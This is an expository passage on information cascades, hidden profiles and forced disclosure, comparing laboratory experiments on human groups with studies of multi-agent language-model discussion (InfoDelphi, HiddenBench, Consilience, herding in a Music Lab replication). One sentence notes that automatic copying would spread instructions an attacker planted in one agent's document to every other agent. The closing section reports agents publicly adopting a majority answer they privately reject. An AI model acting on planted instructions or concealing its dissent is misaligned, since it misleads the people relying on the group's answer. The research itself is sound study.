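Signals can share an origin in the models that interpret documents, as well as in the documents themselves. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors of ten language models judging the same pairs of answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten are worth about 3.5 independent judges, even when they all agree. A full record would therefore name both the evidence and the model that interpreted it.

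### Numbers against reasons

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared exchanging numbers with exchanging rationales. Its system, InfoDelphi, used three agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini, to forecast 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each question came with up to 30 short web documents. The system ranked the documents by keyword, gave the more relevant half to all three agents and divided the rest among them, so with 30 documents each agent saw 15 public and five private ones.

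In the first round, each agent gives a probability and a rationale without seeing the others' answers. In the second, it reads the other agents' probabilities and excerpts from their rationales, then answers again. The system averages the final answers on the log-odds scale and gives more weight to extreme ones. Li and colleagues changed one feature at a time. They scored the forecasts mainly by the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

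| Setting | Brier score | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Default: half the evidence public, two rounds, rationales | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Documents split at random | 0.188 | 76.2% |
| 30% of the evidence public | 0.191 | 75.5% |
| All the evidence public | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Three rounds | 0.196 | 75.7% |
| Equal weights in the final average | 0.196 | 74.9% |
| One round, no exchange | 0.206 | 74.1% |
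| Probabilities exchanged without rationales | 0.211 | 70.4% |

Agents that exchanged only numbers did slightly worse than agents that exchanged nothing. Double counting is a more likely reason than the one Li and colleagues give, a theorem that processing data cannot add information to it. Up to three quarters of the documents behind another agent's number are ones the receiving agent already has, and it cannot subtract their effect. The theorem does not explain the result because an agent's second answer depends on the other agents' numbers as well as its own first answer, and those numbers reflect documents it has never seen. On the street, a household needs only such numbers.

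Agents learned the facts behind each other's forecasts by reading the rationales. One question was whether buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to the public sale of Monad, a cryptocurrency. Two agents answered 97% and 93%, citing reports of a record-breaking sale. The third had the sale page, which showed $276 million, and answered 1%. After reading its rationale, the other two also answered 1%. In another case, all three agents misread a question about a release *on* a certain date as one about a release *by* that date, and corrected themselves after reading each other's reasoning.

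Li and colleagues also conclude that giving every agent the same evidence from the start removes most of the benefit of discussion, but their results support this only weakly. The default setting's score of 0.178 comes from a single run. Over three runs, that setting averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, which is too close to the 0.193 for fully public evidence to distinguish the two. The benefit of exchanging rationales is better supported, since agents that did not exchange them averaged 0.208 over three runs. Exchanging rationales improved the score more with DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 0.184 to 0.163) and less with Llama 4 Scout (from 0.209 to 0.204).

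A perfect reasoner would never do worse with more documents, but a language model might overlook the line that matters. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether commitments to MegaETH's cryptocurrency sale would exceed $1.8 billion. A single agent with every document put the probability at 95%, while InfoDelphi put it at 6%. The true figure was $1.39 billion. The example is weak evidence, though, because one of the InfoDelphi agents had a market page that already showed the outcome.

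Dividing documents among agents doesn't make the documents independent. When the three agents forecast whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November, they all had private reports of the same strikes in June. Each began at 98% and rose above 99% after reading what the others shared. The market resolved to "no", probably because its criteria differed from the agents' reading of the question.

Li and colleagues did not test a version in which agents first answer from their own share of the documents and then hand over those documents, so their experiment cannot show whether disclosing a rationale works better than disclosing the evidence behind it. At most, it supports delaying disclosure until each agent has formed a view.

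### How a rule can compel disclosure

One simple rule is to collect sealed reports before any discussion. Each agent writes down what it observed, where the observation came from and how strongly it bears on the state. A collector allows no changes to the reports and releases them all at once, and then the agents talk and vote. The first round of InfoDelphi comes close to this. Each agent must submit a probability, a rationale and a list of the documents it used before it sees any other agent's answer, although the other agents don't see the list.

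Sealing the reports guarantees that no member can copy or defer to another's report, so the reports cannot form a cascade. It also gives every member a hearing. Schlesinger's objections to the Bay of Pigs landing would have reached everyone in the room instead of two people. But what members disclose depends heavily on the wording of the form. If the van buyers have to state which van they prefer, the collector gets three votes for B. If they have to list every fact they know about each van, the service record should come out. The collector still cannot tell whether a list is complete or true.

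Automatic copying takes the choice of what to disclose away from the agent. A language model receives its evidence as text that passes through other software, and this software can copy every document, search result and tool output into a shared record as it arrives, along with its source and the time. The agent cannot select or reword the evidence, and nobody has to trust its labels. Of these rules, only automatic copying fully meets the definition of forced disclosure, because the others require an agent to answer but let it decide what to say.

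Jain and Krishnamurthy analyse a limited form of disclosure, in which each agent's observation goes to the next L agents and all agents after them see only its action. To protect privacy, the system can pass on a few features that a model extracted from the text instead of the text itself. They prove that a cascade still forms in finite time, with probability one, because the public belief built from older actions eventually outweighs the L + 1 observations that an agent can read. A shared record that drops old entries therefore only postpones a cascade. To prevent one, the record has to keep every observation available to every later agent.

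Copying captures only what passes through the monitored channel. An agent can decline to open a document it expects to be unwelcome, and a household can call its customer from someone else's phone. The copied material may also go unread, especially when a hundred agents each add thirty documents. And if an attacker has planted instructions in one agent's document, copying delivers those instructions to all the other agents.

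To reduce the amount of reading, a controller (a program or a chairperson) can read the shared record, pick an agent, ask it for a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned, add the reply to the record and repeat. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) built a controller that sends these requests to the agent that has spoken least. Its statistical guarantee covers the controller's choice of request, but not whether the agent answers fully or truthfully.

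The controller does not know who holds the missing fact, and the quietest agent may have nothing to add. An agent that holds the fact can also reply that it has nothing. If the controller can access an automatic log, it can check that reply against what the agent received, but not against anything the agent learned another way.

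## Does disclosure correct collective error in human groups?

A rule can require every household's report to be posted on the board, but the households still have to read the reports and weigh them sensibly. Laboratory experiments can test whether people do this, because the experimenter knows the true state and every signal, and can work out what a perfect reasoner would have chosen. The experimenter can also force disclosure without anyone's cooperation by showing each participant's signal on everyone else's screen. Few experiments on collective error have done this. Most let participants talk, or change what they are paid for, and then check whether they reveal their signals.

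### Cascades in the laboratory

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reported the first laboratory cascades in 1997. They randomly selected one of two urns that held different mixes of balls. Participants then took turns in a random order. Each privately saw one ball from the urn and announced a guess about which urn it was, knowing all the earlier guesses but none of the earlier balls. Participants earned money for correct guesses. Some followed the earlier guesses even when their own ball was evidence for the other urn.

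Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and found cascades again. When they instead paid participants whenever most of the group guessed correctly, even if a participant's own guess was wrong, cascades became much rarer.

Suppose nine households share one roof and will hire whichever roofer most of them name. Each has heard from one customer, whose report is right 70% of the time. If the households name a roofer in turn and each tries to be right individually, following its own report to break ties, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. That falls to 9.9% if each names the roofer its own customer favoured. The third household can still improve its own chance of being right by copying the first two when they agree, but it now benefits only if the majority is right, so it does best to follow its own report.

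No participant in this version disclosed which ball they drew. The payment made their guesses informative, which has the same effect as disclosure in a model with two signals and two actions. But this works only where people care more about the group's answer than their own, and each household on the original street is concerned with its own roof.

In a third version, Hung and Plott paid participants more for agreeing with the majority than for being right, and substantial cascades formed. An adviser whose standing depends on agreeing with the group has a similar incentive, and asking for honest opinions doesn't change it.

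Participants can also reveal their signals unintentionally, through how long they take to decide. After two hirings, a household with a favourable report is 88% sure that the newcomer is good, while one with an unfavourable report is only 57% sure. Both hire him, but the second faces a much closer decision and will probably take longer. Frydman and Krajbich (2022), in *Using Response Times to Infer Others’ Private Information*, tested this idea in a standard cascade experiment. Response times carried information that the choices did not, and participants who could see them were more likely to break away from a wrong cascade.

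This is a rough, involuntary form of disclosure. Krajbich warned in a university release carried by Medical Xpress (2021) that a slow choice may sometimes indicate careful thought instead of doubt. People who know others are timing them could also learn to answer quickly.

### Publishing every signal

The most direct test of forced disclosure is the urn experiment by Agranov and colleagues, in which groups guessed repeatedly. The software displayed the draws automatically, so nobody could withhold or misstate one. Participants played ten games, each with a new group, and a table on the screen showed the full history. One randomly chosen guess determined the payment, which was $20 if right and $5 if wrong. If only the final guess had counted, participants who saw each other's guesses could have used the earlier ones to announce their draws.

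Before looking at what people did, the researchers calculated how often perfect reasoners in groups of eight would guess correctly. For reasoners who see others' guesses but not others' draws, the researchers assumed that each one tries only to be right in the current round.

| What each participant sees | Round 2 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own draws | 60% | 73% | 81% |
| Own draws and others' guesses | 60% | 84% | 90% |
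| Everyone's draws | 71% | 96% | over 99% |

Real participants did worse than perfect reasoners would have, but the conditions ranked in the same order. Averaged over all rounds after the first, seeing other people's guesses raised the share of correct answers by 7.6 percentage points compared with seeing only one's own draws. Seeing their draws instead of their guesses added another 7.8 points, and seeing both added 5.1 more. Publishing the draws to people who could already see each other's guesses therefore raised accuracy by about 13 points, whereas it would have raised the accuracy of perfect reasoners by roughly ten.

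The 13-point comparison is the most reliable, because only three sessions showed draws alone, and all three were online. The extra 5.1 points from seeing guesses as well as draws are much less certain, with a standard error of 2.8 points, so the true benefit could be close to zero. The case for keeping choices public alongside signals is therefore weaker than the case for publishing the signals.

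Groups of eight had a 6.5-point advantage over groups of four when participants could see everything. When they could see only guesses, the advantage was 0.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Even so, many participants used the published draws poorly. In the second round they had eight balls in front of them and needed only to name the more common colour, but about one in six did not. Most later mistakes came when the two colours were nearly tied. In those cases, participants who saw only the draws chose the leading colour 73% of the time, compared with 79% for those who also saw guesses.

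Part of the problem is that people give a lead less weight when the sample is larger. Two red balls and no green ones are as strong evidence as 102 red balls and 100 green, because each green ball cancels a red one, but most people find the first more convincing. In the model that Agranov and colleagues fitted to their data, participants divide the lead by roughly the square root of the number of balls. A lead of ten among a hundred balls then moves them about as much as a lead of five among twenty-five, although it is worth twice as much on the log-likelihood scale. People on a street with hundreds of reports on its board would therefore underreact to a modest majority. Showing them the running total might help, but Agranov and colleagues didn't test this.

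Voting removes some of these errors. In groups that saw all the draws, a guess with a strict majority was right more than 90% of the time on average, whether or not guesses were visible. When members misread the table in different ways, their errors partly cancel out.

Participants who relied more on others' guesses when the draws were close also did better. Among those with low scores on a short reasoning test, the half who relied on others more were right 86% of the time and the other half 70%. Among high scorers, the figures were 91% and 81%. Copying may not have caused the whole difference, since people who pay attention to the guesses may also pay more attention to everything else on the screen.

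### Letting people talk

Group members more often learn what others know by talking than by reading a published table of draws. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) gave each member of a group a private signal about which of two jars had been randomly selected. The group then voted under rules ranging from simple majority to unanimity, and some groups could exchange free-form messages before voting. The results depended heavily on the voting rule when groups couldn't exchange messages. Communication shrank the differences between rules and led to better decisions. Most participants reported their signals truthfully, although they were not required to.

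So a group with a common aim may need only the opportunity to speak. But the experiment made disclosure easy. Participants could report their signal, the colour of a ball, in one word, and everyone knew that it mattered. Nobody had a reputation at stake, whereas members of a real committee may expect to be judged on the record of what they say.

When people act one after another and each talks only to the person just before them, disclosure can in theory fail even if everyone is rational and honest. *Taking the Road Less Traveled* (Cao and Hirshleifer, 2002) shows that a wrong cascade can last forever if each person learns only their immediate predecessor's private signal. The same is true if each person can learn everything their predecessor knows, including what that predecessor heard from others, but has to pay a small cost for the conversation.

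The effort of asking matters because each new report is less useful to a household that has already heard many. Once a household is nearly sure which roofer to hire, another conversation is unlikely to change its mind, so even a five-minute visit next door isn't worth the trouble. But a household that skips the visit has no earlier reports to pass on, so later households never hear them, though they might have made good use of them. Cao and Hirshleifer call this a conversational externality. A noticeboard avoids it because each household can read the earlier reports without relying on the previous household to collect them.

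Sharing results instead of signals may not correct the error, because people only see results for the options they have tried. If every household on a street hires an established roofing firm and refuses a newcomer, the neighbors can discuss leaks for years without learning anything about the newcomer's work. Even when both options have been tried, sharing results can lower average accuracy, because it can start a cascade earlier and make the first few choices less informative.

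Goeree and Yariv's groups avoided most of these problems. All members could talk before anyone voted, and reading a message took almost no effort.

Publishing only some of the evidence can be worse than publishing none. In the experiment in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (2015), each committee member had a private signal, and all saw the same expert signal, which was more accurate than any one member's. Kawamura and Vlaseros describe the expert's opinion as a "double-edged sword".

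Suppose nine committee members each have a signal that is right 70% of the time, and the expert is right 80% of the time. Each member is individually more likely to be right by following the expert, but if all nine do so, the committee is wrong 20% of the time. If they ignore the expert and vote on their own signals, it is wrong 9.9% of the time. If they disclose all ten signals and weigh them properly, the error falls to 7.4%. A committee that discloses only the expert's signal may therefore do worse than it would without the expert.

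### Do people break cascades anyway?

The theory of cascades assumes that people follow others whenever the odds favour it, but many experimental participants don't. Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of many cascade experiments found that people follow their own signal more often than they should. On the street, the third household would often refuse the newcomer after an unfavourable report, even though hiring him is right 57% of the time.

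The size of this bias is in dispute. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, object that Weizsäcker's method estimated the initial odds and the quality of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set both and told participants what they were. Errors in those estimates could make sensible behaviour look irrational. With more data and a modified method, the three researchers later found that people do overweight their own signals, but by less than Weizsäcker had reported. Later work by De Filippis and colleagues found the bias only when a person's signal conflicts with what others have done, which is the case that matters for a cascade.

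This stubbornness helps the group. Suppose that in a cascade of hirings, one in five households with an unfavourable report refuses the newcomer anyway. Each household then has a 14% chance of refusing him if he is bad and a 6% chance if he is good, so refusals are more than twice as common in wrong cascades as in right ones. A refusal also shows everybody that the household heard an unfavourable report. If it comes soon after the first two hirings, it lowers the public belief that he is good from 75% to 57%, and the next household again follows its own customer. In long laboratory sequences, cascades tend to collapse and form again, and wrong ones collapse more readily.

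Stubborn households make the permanent error of the simplest model a poor forecast for real people, and comparisons that use that model as the baseline exaggerate what disclosure gains. But disclosure still has advantages over relying on stubborn households. In the example, four out of five unfavourable reports stay hidden, and the household that reveals one does so by making what is probably the wrong choice for its own roof. The noticeboard reveals all five reports, and each household can still choose the roofer who is more likely to be good. Because a stubborn household might have refused, each further hiring is also weak evidence in the newcomer's favour, and after about seven more hirings a single refusal no longer ends the cascade.

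Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) found in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* that when participants on a network guess repeatedly and see only their neighbours' past guesses, they react too little to new information and copy better-informed neighbours too rarely.

In other settings people rely on each other far too much. In the urn paper, Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) in which four participants at a time moved simultaneously after seeing all the earlier moves. Suppose the households on the street post in groups of four, each reporting the total strength of the evidence it knows of. Each total in the second group already includes all four reports from the first. A household in the third group that adds up the second group's totals counts the first group's reports four times, so it has to subtract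 them three times, which means moving against the first group. Participants rarely made this kind of correction, and they would have done much better by ignoring their predecessors and using only their own signals.

Giving their own signals too much weight would have protected the participants here. Labelled individual reports would have done the same without requiring the subtraction. Double counting is therefore a better argument for disclosure than the other mistake, because the participants' ordinary habits did not correct it.

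### Facts that only one member knows

In urn experiments, participants all know that the others have seen a ball and that its color is relevant, whereas in a hidden profile, members don't know which of their facts the others lack. Stasser and Titus found that student groups with a hidden profile usually missed the best candidate, while groups whose members all had all the facts usually found it.

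The meta-analysis *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) found that groups talked much more about facts everyone already had than about facts only one member knew, and were far less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026), discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, still below the 60.4% reached by people who had every fact from the start.

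Lu and colleagues also found that groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of their unshared facts. The share of those facts that a group mentioned was more strongly related to decision quality than the share of the discussion spent on them. This suggests that a disclosure rule should aim for a complete list rather than a long debate about a few items. But the evidence is a correlation across groups, and groups that mention more facts may also be better at using them.

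A chairperson might ask people to share everything they know. Stasser, Taylor and Hanna (1989), in *Information Sampling in Structured and Unstructured Discussions of Three- and Six-Person Groups*, told some groups to go through the facts before saying which option they preferred. These groups discussed more facts, but most of the increase, especially in the larger groups, was in facts that everybody already knew.

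Encouragement has to make disclosure almost certain before the van buyers reliably choose van A. When each fact has an even chance of being mentioned, they choose it only one time in eight. If encouragement raises that chance to three in four, all three of van A's private good points come up 42% of the time. For the right choice to be 90% likely, each fact needs about a 97% chance of being mentioned. A general request to speak up probably won't raise the chance that high, though a rule that requires every member to submit a written list might.

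Disclosing every fact may still not correct the error. In these experiments, the groups with full information had all the facts before anybody formed a preference, but a committee that discloses its facts in a meeting usually has members who have already made up their minds. In *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) had participants study a partial set of facts that favoured the wrong option and then choose an option. Participants next read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. Many kept their first choice, even though no group was present to press them to conform. They judged facts that supported it to be more important and more believable than facts against it.

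This forced disclosure often failed. The van example suggests that a small bias is enough to cause the failure. Hearing the other two points for A should change a buyer's mind, since A then leads three to two. If the buyer gives each new point only half its proper weight, the options tie at two each. In a hidden profile, the pooled evidence often favours the right option by a small margin, and a modest discount on facts heard late is enough to cancel it. The same discount would do much less harm where the pooled evidence is overwhelming, as it is after many rounds in an urn experiment.

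The remedy is to disclose before people commit themselves, and to disclose facts before preferences. *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) found that people who learned the other members' preferences at the outset paid less attention to the facts that followed, and chose worse. In the urn experiment, seeing other people's guesses did no harm and probably helped, but those guesses came from people who had seen all the published draws. In a hidden profile, members form their first preferences from evidence that points the wrong way, so voting before the facts are shared spreads that error. Once the facts are shared, a vote can correct mistakes in weighing them.

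## Does forced disclosure correct errors in groups of language models?

Language models follow each other's choices too, and in one large experiment most of them did so more than people. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues reported the experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), which used 168,480 language-model agents to repeat Music Lab, a 2006 study by Salganik, Dodds and Watts. In the original study, visitors to a website chose among 48 unknown songs, and some could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one. Visible counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict.

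The agents worked from the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs, without audio. Each agent in turn looked through the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and recommended as many of them as it liked. The researchers ran 17 separate "worlds" for each of 13 models. In one world, the agents knew nothing of each other. In eight, they saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and in the other eight, they also saw the titles sorted by that number.

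The researchers then measured how much the recommendations in each world differed from those of agents working alone. On average, the difference was about nine times the human figure when agents saw counts in random order, and four times when the list was sorted. More capable models herded less. With sorted lists, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small model Gemma 3 4B differed more than eight times as much.

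People in Music Lab also corrected themselves better than the models did. In 15 of its 16 worlds with visible counts, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones had. Among the models, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and with sorted lists the average change was about zero. The first thirty agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did for all 13 models with sorted lists and for 12 of the 13 without sorted lists.

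The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants listened to real songs and chose how many to try. Songs also have no correct ranking, so "error" here means only a departure from what the same model would choose alone. Since no agent could read another's impressions of the lyrics, the experiment cannot show whether disclosure would have helped. Disclosure would probably not have solved the whole problem, because a song that nobody picks produces no impressions to disclose. When the researchers let each agent read twelve songs instead of four, the herding weakened.

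*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, raises the more general objection that many apparent social effects come from the design of the prompt. One of the studies it repeats is a herding experiment in which a single agent read how many others had chosen each answer and could then change its own. No other agents took part. In the repeat, the agent had to work out the others' views from a round-table conversation. The odds that it changed its answer were about one and a half times as high with the original prompt. Models may also be able to identify what a study is testing. Six recent models, given only the instructions from studies of conformity, correctly identified the purpose about 84% of the time.

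This objection is weaker against the Music Lab replication. Its counts came from the agents' own recommendations, and an agent in a real recommendation system might well see such counts. The audit also concerns claims about human society, whereas this section is about how groups of models behave. A round table might even reduce herding because agents in a conversation can hear each other's reasons as well as their verdicts, which would support disclosure.

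The audit does give good reason not to assume that a herding rate measured with one prompt will hold for another. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents running the small model Mistral 7B how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post. An agent shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 out of 10 accounts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 out of 100 had.

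### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Li, Naito and Shirado, whose human groups the previous section described, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. Each task has a right answer, so researchers can test whether a group recovers it.

In one task, four village leaders have to choose an evacuation route: across a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or up a road to North Hill. North Hill looks worst from the facts that all four know, because its school offers little privacy and a mudslide has blocked the footpaths. Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water, which together rule out the bridge. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck,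 so the tunnel is ruled out too. None of these four facts rules out a route alone, so leaders who exchanged only their probabilities could stay wrong, like Alice and Bob with their two coins.

The agents don't know that their facts differ. They vote, take turns speaking over several rounds, and vote again. Averaged over 15 models, 30.1% of the final votes were right, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts from the start. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion but 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano's accuracy did not improve with discussion.

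On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with 24 groups of four people, who had fifteen minutes to chat and earned a bonus if everyone chose correctly.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 reasoned better than people from complete evidence but was worse at assembling it. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for the model.

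The weaker models tended to agree on an answer before the private facts came up. The best models pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for others. Longer discussion did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after fifteen rounds and 13.3% after twenty, although with so few tasks the decline could be due to chance.

Larger groups gained less from discussion. It improved GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four and less than one in groups of seven, though groups of seven had only five tasks. Some decline is expected when the answer depends on every private fact. If each fact has a three-in-four chance of coming up, the three van buyers have a 42% chance of hearing them all, compared with 13% for a group of seven.

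### Asking agents to share and making them share

Li and colleagues tried several remedies, some on the three tasks that people had also done and others on a set of 18 tasks that includes those three.

| Remedy | Tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary discussion) | 3 | 23.3% | 88.9% |
| Telling agents that their facts differ | 3 | 36.7% | – |
| Telling agents to share everything | 3 | 46.7% | – |
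| One dissenter among the four agents | 3 | 49.2% | 30.6% |
| None (ordinary discussion) | 18 | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A summary after each round | 18 | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange of facts, then a decision | 18 | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Automatic disclosure | 18 | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Under automatic disclosure, software attached everything an agent knew to its first message, so the agent couldn't choose what the others received. Both models then answered nearly every task correctly. The facts that everyone shared appeared four times in the record and each private fact only once, but this repetition didn't keep the models from using the private facts.

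GPT-4.1 agents that were only told to share everything scored 46.7% on three tasks. Automatic disclosure averaged 92.6% across 18 tasks, including those three. Even if it scored 100% on the other fifteen, it must have scored at least about 56% on these three to reach that average. Automatic disclosure therefore beat the instruction to share by at least about nine points, and possibly by much more.

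Asking agents to share their facts may fall short partly because of the experiment's design. Under the standard prompt, agents had to keep each message to one or two sentences, but an agent in the evacuation task had eight facts to report. An agent that has to choose which facts to share will often choose badly, since it doesn't know which ones the others already have.

The low starting scores on the 18 tasks also make the gain look larger than it would usually be. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored about 34% after ordinary discussion and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55%, compared with 3.7% and 17.3% in the table. If automatic disclosure worked as well on all 65 tasks as on these 18, it would still add nearly 60 points for GPT-4.1 and a little over 40 for Gemini.

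The exchange protocol came closest to automatic disclosure without taking the choice away from the agents. In each of two rounds, every agent had to state one or two facts that bore on the decision and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Nobody told the agents that their facts differed. The protocol also raised the smaller model Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%. The result is encouraging for groups whose members cannot simply hand over their files, but the quota suited the tasks. An agent that must name up to four facts in all has a good chance of mentioning a single private fact, but it would leave most of them out if it had thirty.

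Summaries helped Gemini-2.5-Flash agents but did little for GPT-4.1 agents. A summary can only contain information that agents have already shared, and the Gemini agents presumably shared more of what they knew.

Dissent was an even less reliable substitute for evidence. When Li and colleagues instructed one agent in a group of four to be adversarial, accuracy roughly doubled for GPT-4.1 and rose from zero to 27.8% for GPT-5-mini, but it fell from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. An agent instructed to disagree does so whether or not the group is wrong, and the disruption does more harm to a group that was already pooling its facts well.

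### What the high scores depend on

Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidate tasks and kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when each had only its own. They wrote three more tasks by hand and adapted five from studies of people. Automatic disclosure then gave GPT-4.1 agents the same complete evidence, from which they could already usually find the answer, so their score of 92.6% mainly confirms that talking to each other afterwards did not lead them to the wrong one. The 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash is more informative, because that model had no part in the selection.

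Across the 15 models, accuracy with all the facts ranged from 43.5% to 98.1%. A model that misreads complete evidence will still misread it when a rule forces agents to disclose their private signals.

The selection also guarantees that partial evidence misleads in every task. The scores therefore measure how well disclosure corrects errors in hidden-profile tasks, but not how often real groups face such tasks. Disclosure has little to correct when each member's share of the evidence already favors the right answer.

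The tasks were also an easy test of disclosure in other ways. No agent had a reason to lie or withhold facts, and all the evidence in the evacuation task consisted of eleven short statements. All four agents ran on the same model, so none had to interpret evidence recorded by a different kind of agent.

### Requesting one fact at a time

Babu and colleagues' *Consilience* controller bases each request on the state of the discussion. After each message, every agent reports a probability for each option. From these reports and the transcript, the controller works out how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message repeated old material or added new evidence, how long the discussion has run, and whether the group has become confident too early.

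In the simplest version, the controller applies fixed rules to these measurements to choose one of four requests. If the group is confident although it has heard little new evidence, the controller asks for a challenge to the leading answer. If the agents disagree, it asks for an explanation of the disagreement. If the discussion is repetitive, it asks for a fact that nobody has mentioned. Otherwise it asks for facts that help distinguish the options. Challenges and explanations go to the agent whose probabilities are furthest from the group's average, and requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least.

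The controller can also check a request before making it. It tries every kind of request on a copy of the discussion, measures how the agents' probabilities change, and replaces its first choice if that request's result falls too far short of the best one. The statistical guarantee comes from this step, but it takes a lot of computation because the agents have to respond to several requests for each one used in the actual discussion.

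On HiddenBench, the rule-based controller averaged 83% across 12 models. Agents that simply took turns averaged 27%, and agents that had all the evidence but didn't discuss it averaged 70%. The controller scored higher than the agents with all the evidence on 11 of the 12 models.

These averages may not rest on the same tasks, since the controller's scores are consistent with 45 runs per model and the other scores with 195. A second set of results, without the checking step, avoids this problem. On 15 models and what appear to be all 65 tasks, the controller averaged 84%, compared with 73% for complete evidence, and scored higher on 14 of the models. On the 12 models in both sets, it averaged 83% with the check and 82% without. The guarantee therefore seems to add very little accuracy for the extra work it requires.

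Agents with part of the evidence can do better under the controller than agents with all of it, because weaker models often overlook or confuse facts when they receive them in one block. The small model Qwen3-4B was right 37% of the time with all the facts and 83% of the time under the controller. For the five models that scored above 87% with complete evidence, the controller raised the average only from 91% to 94%. For the other ten, it raised the average from 64% to 79%.

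But the agents under the controller also had several rounds of discussion and a reason to think about each fact as it arrived, while the agents with complete evidence answered immediately. The natural comparison would be to give every agent all the evidence and then have the same controller run the discussion. Without that comparison, these results support working through disclosed evidence in stages, but not disclosing less of it.

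Babu and colleagues also removed each kind of request in turn. Accuracy fell most without requests to quiet agents, and next most without requests for unmentioned facts. Removing requests to explain disagreements made the least difference. So most of the benefit appears to come from getting agents to share facts, which fits what Li and colleagues found.

Disclosure on its own had less favourable results in a second set of tasks. Babu and colleagues used a language model to generate problems in which a group plans a trip together, and tested 12 models on them.

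| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Own facts only, no discussion | 25% |
| All the facts, no discussion | 37% |
| Own facts, agents take turns to speak | 50% |
| Own facts, rule-based controller | 65% |
| Own facts, controller that is itself a language model and can call a vote | 67% |

Here, agents that had every fact did worse than agents that started with only their own facts and talked to each other. Even Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger models, was right only 52% of the time with all the facts, but 92% of the time under a controller that ran on the same model. In such a case, publishing the evidence gives agents the facts they lack, but they still have to combine those facts correctly. HiddenBench makes this problem hard to see because it includes few tasks that GPT-4.1 could not solve from complete evidence.

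### Opinions and evidence in newer models

Most of the models in HiddenBench date from 2025, but Babu and colleagues found the same error in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model. It was right 95% of the time when it had all the facts, but only 43% of the time when the facts were divided among agents that took turns speaking. With the controller, it solved every task.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each round they asked every agent for two answers, one for the group to see and one that they promised to show to nobody. They say that an agent *withholds* its dissent if it privately disagreed with the visible majority but then publicly gave the majority's answer. The private answer is only what a model writes when told that nobody will look, so it may not be what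 the model "really" believes.

Their mathematical model asks when a correct minority can win over a group that starts out wrong. Let c be the rate at which agents withhold dissent. Let a be the chance that an agent that withholds also adopts the majority's answer in private, and let γ be the net rate at which visible dissent moves agents towards the right answer. The minority grows if the converts it gains by speaking outnumber the members it loses by keeping quiet:

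(1 − c)γ > ca

The group can recover when c, the share of dissents its members withhold, is below γ/(γ + a). If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, for instance, that limit is about 55%. The formula describes a group in which almost everyone is wrong at first and each agent sees at least three others.

Groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rose above this threshold. This held on HiddenBench, a set of medical cases, and a hiring task that Mansuri and colleagues wrote. The pattern was unclear on a fourth set of tasks, questions that require several documents. Instructing agents to answer honestly even when everyone else disagreed reduced withholding and increased the gain, while instructing them to value cohesion increased withholding and reduced the gain.

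Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, withheld less dissent than other models but adopted the majority's answer in private more often. Groups gained more from discussion when the researchers switched reasoning off. Reasoning models herded less in the Music Lab replication, where they saw only counts, but this advantage does not seem to carry over to discussion in which the evidence is divided among the agents.

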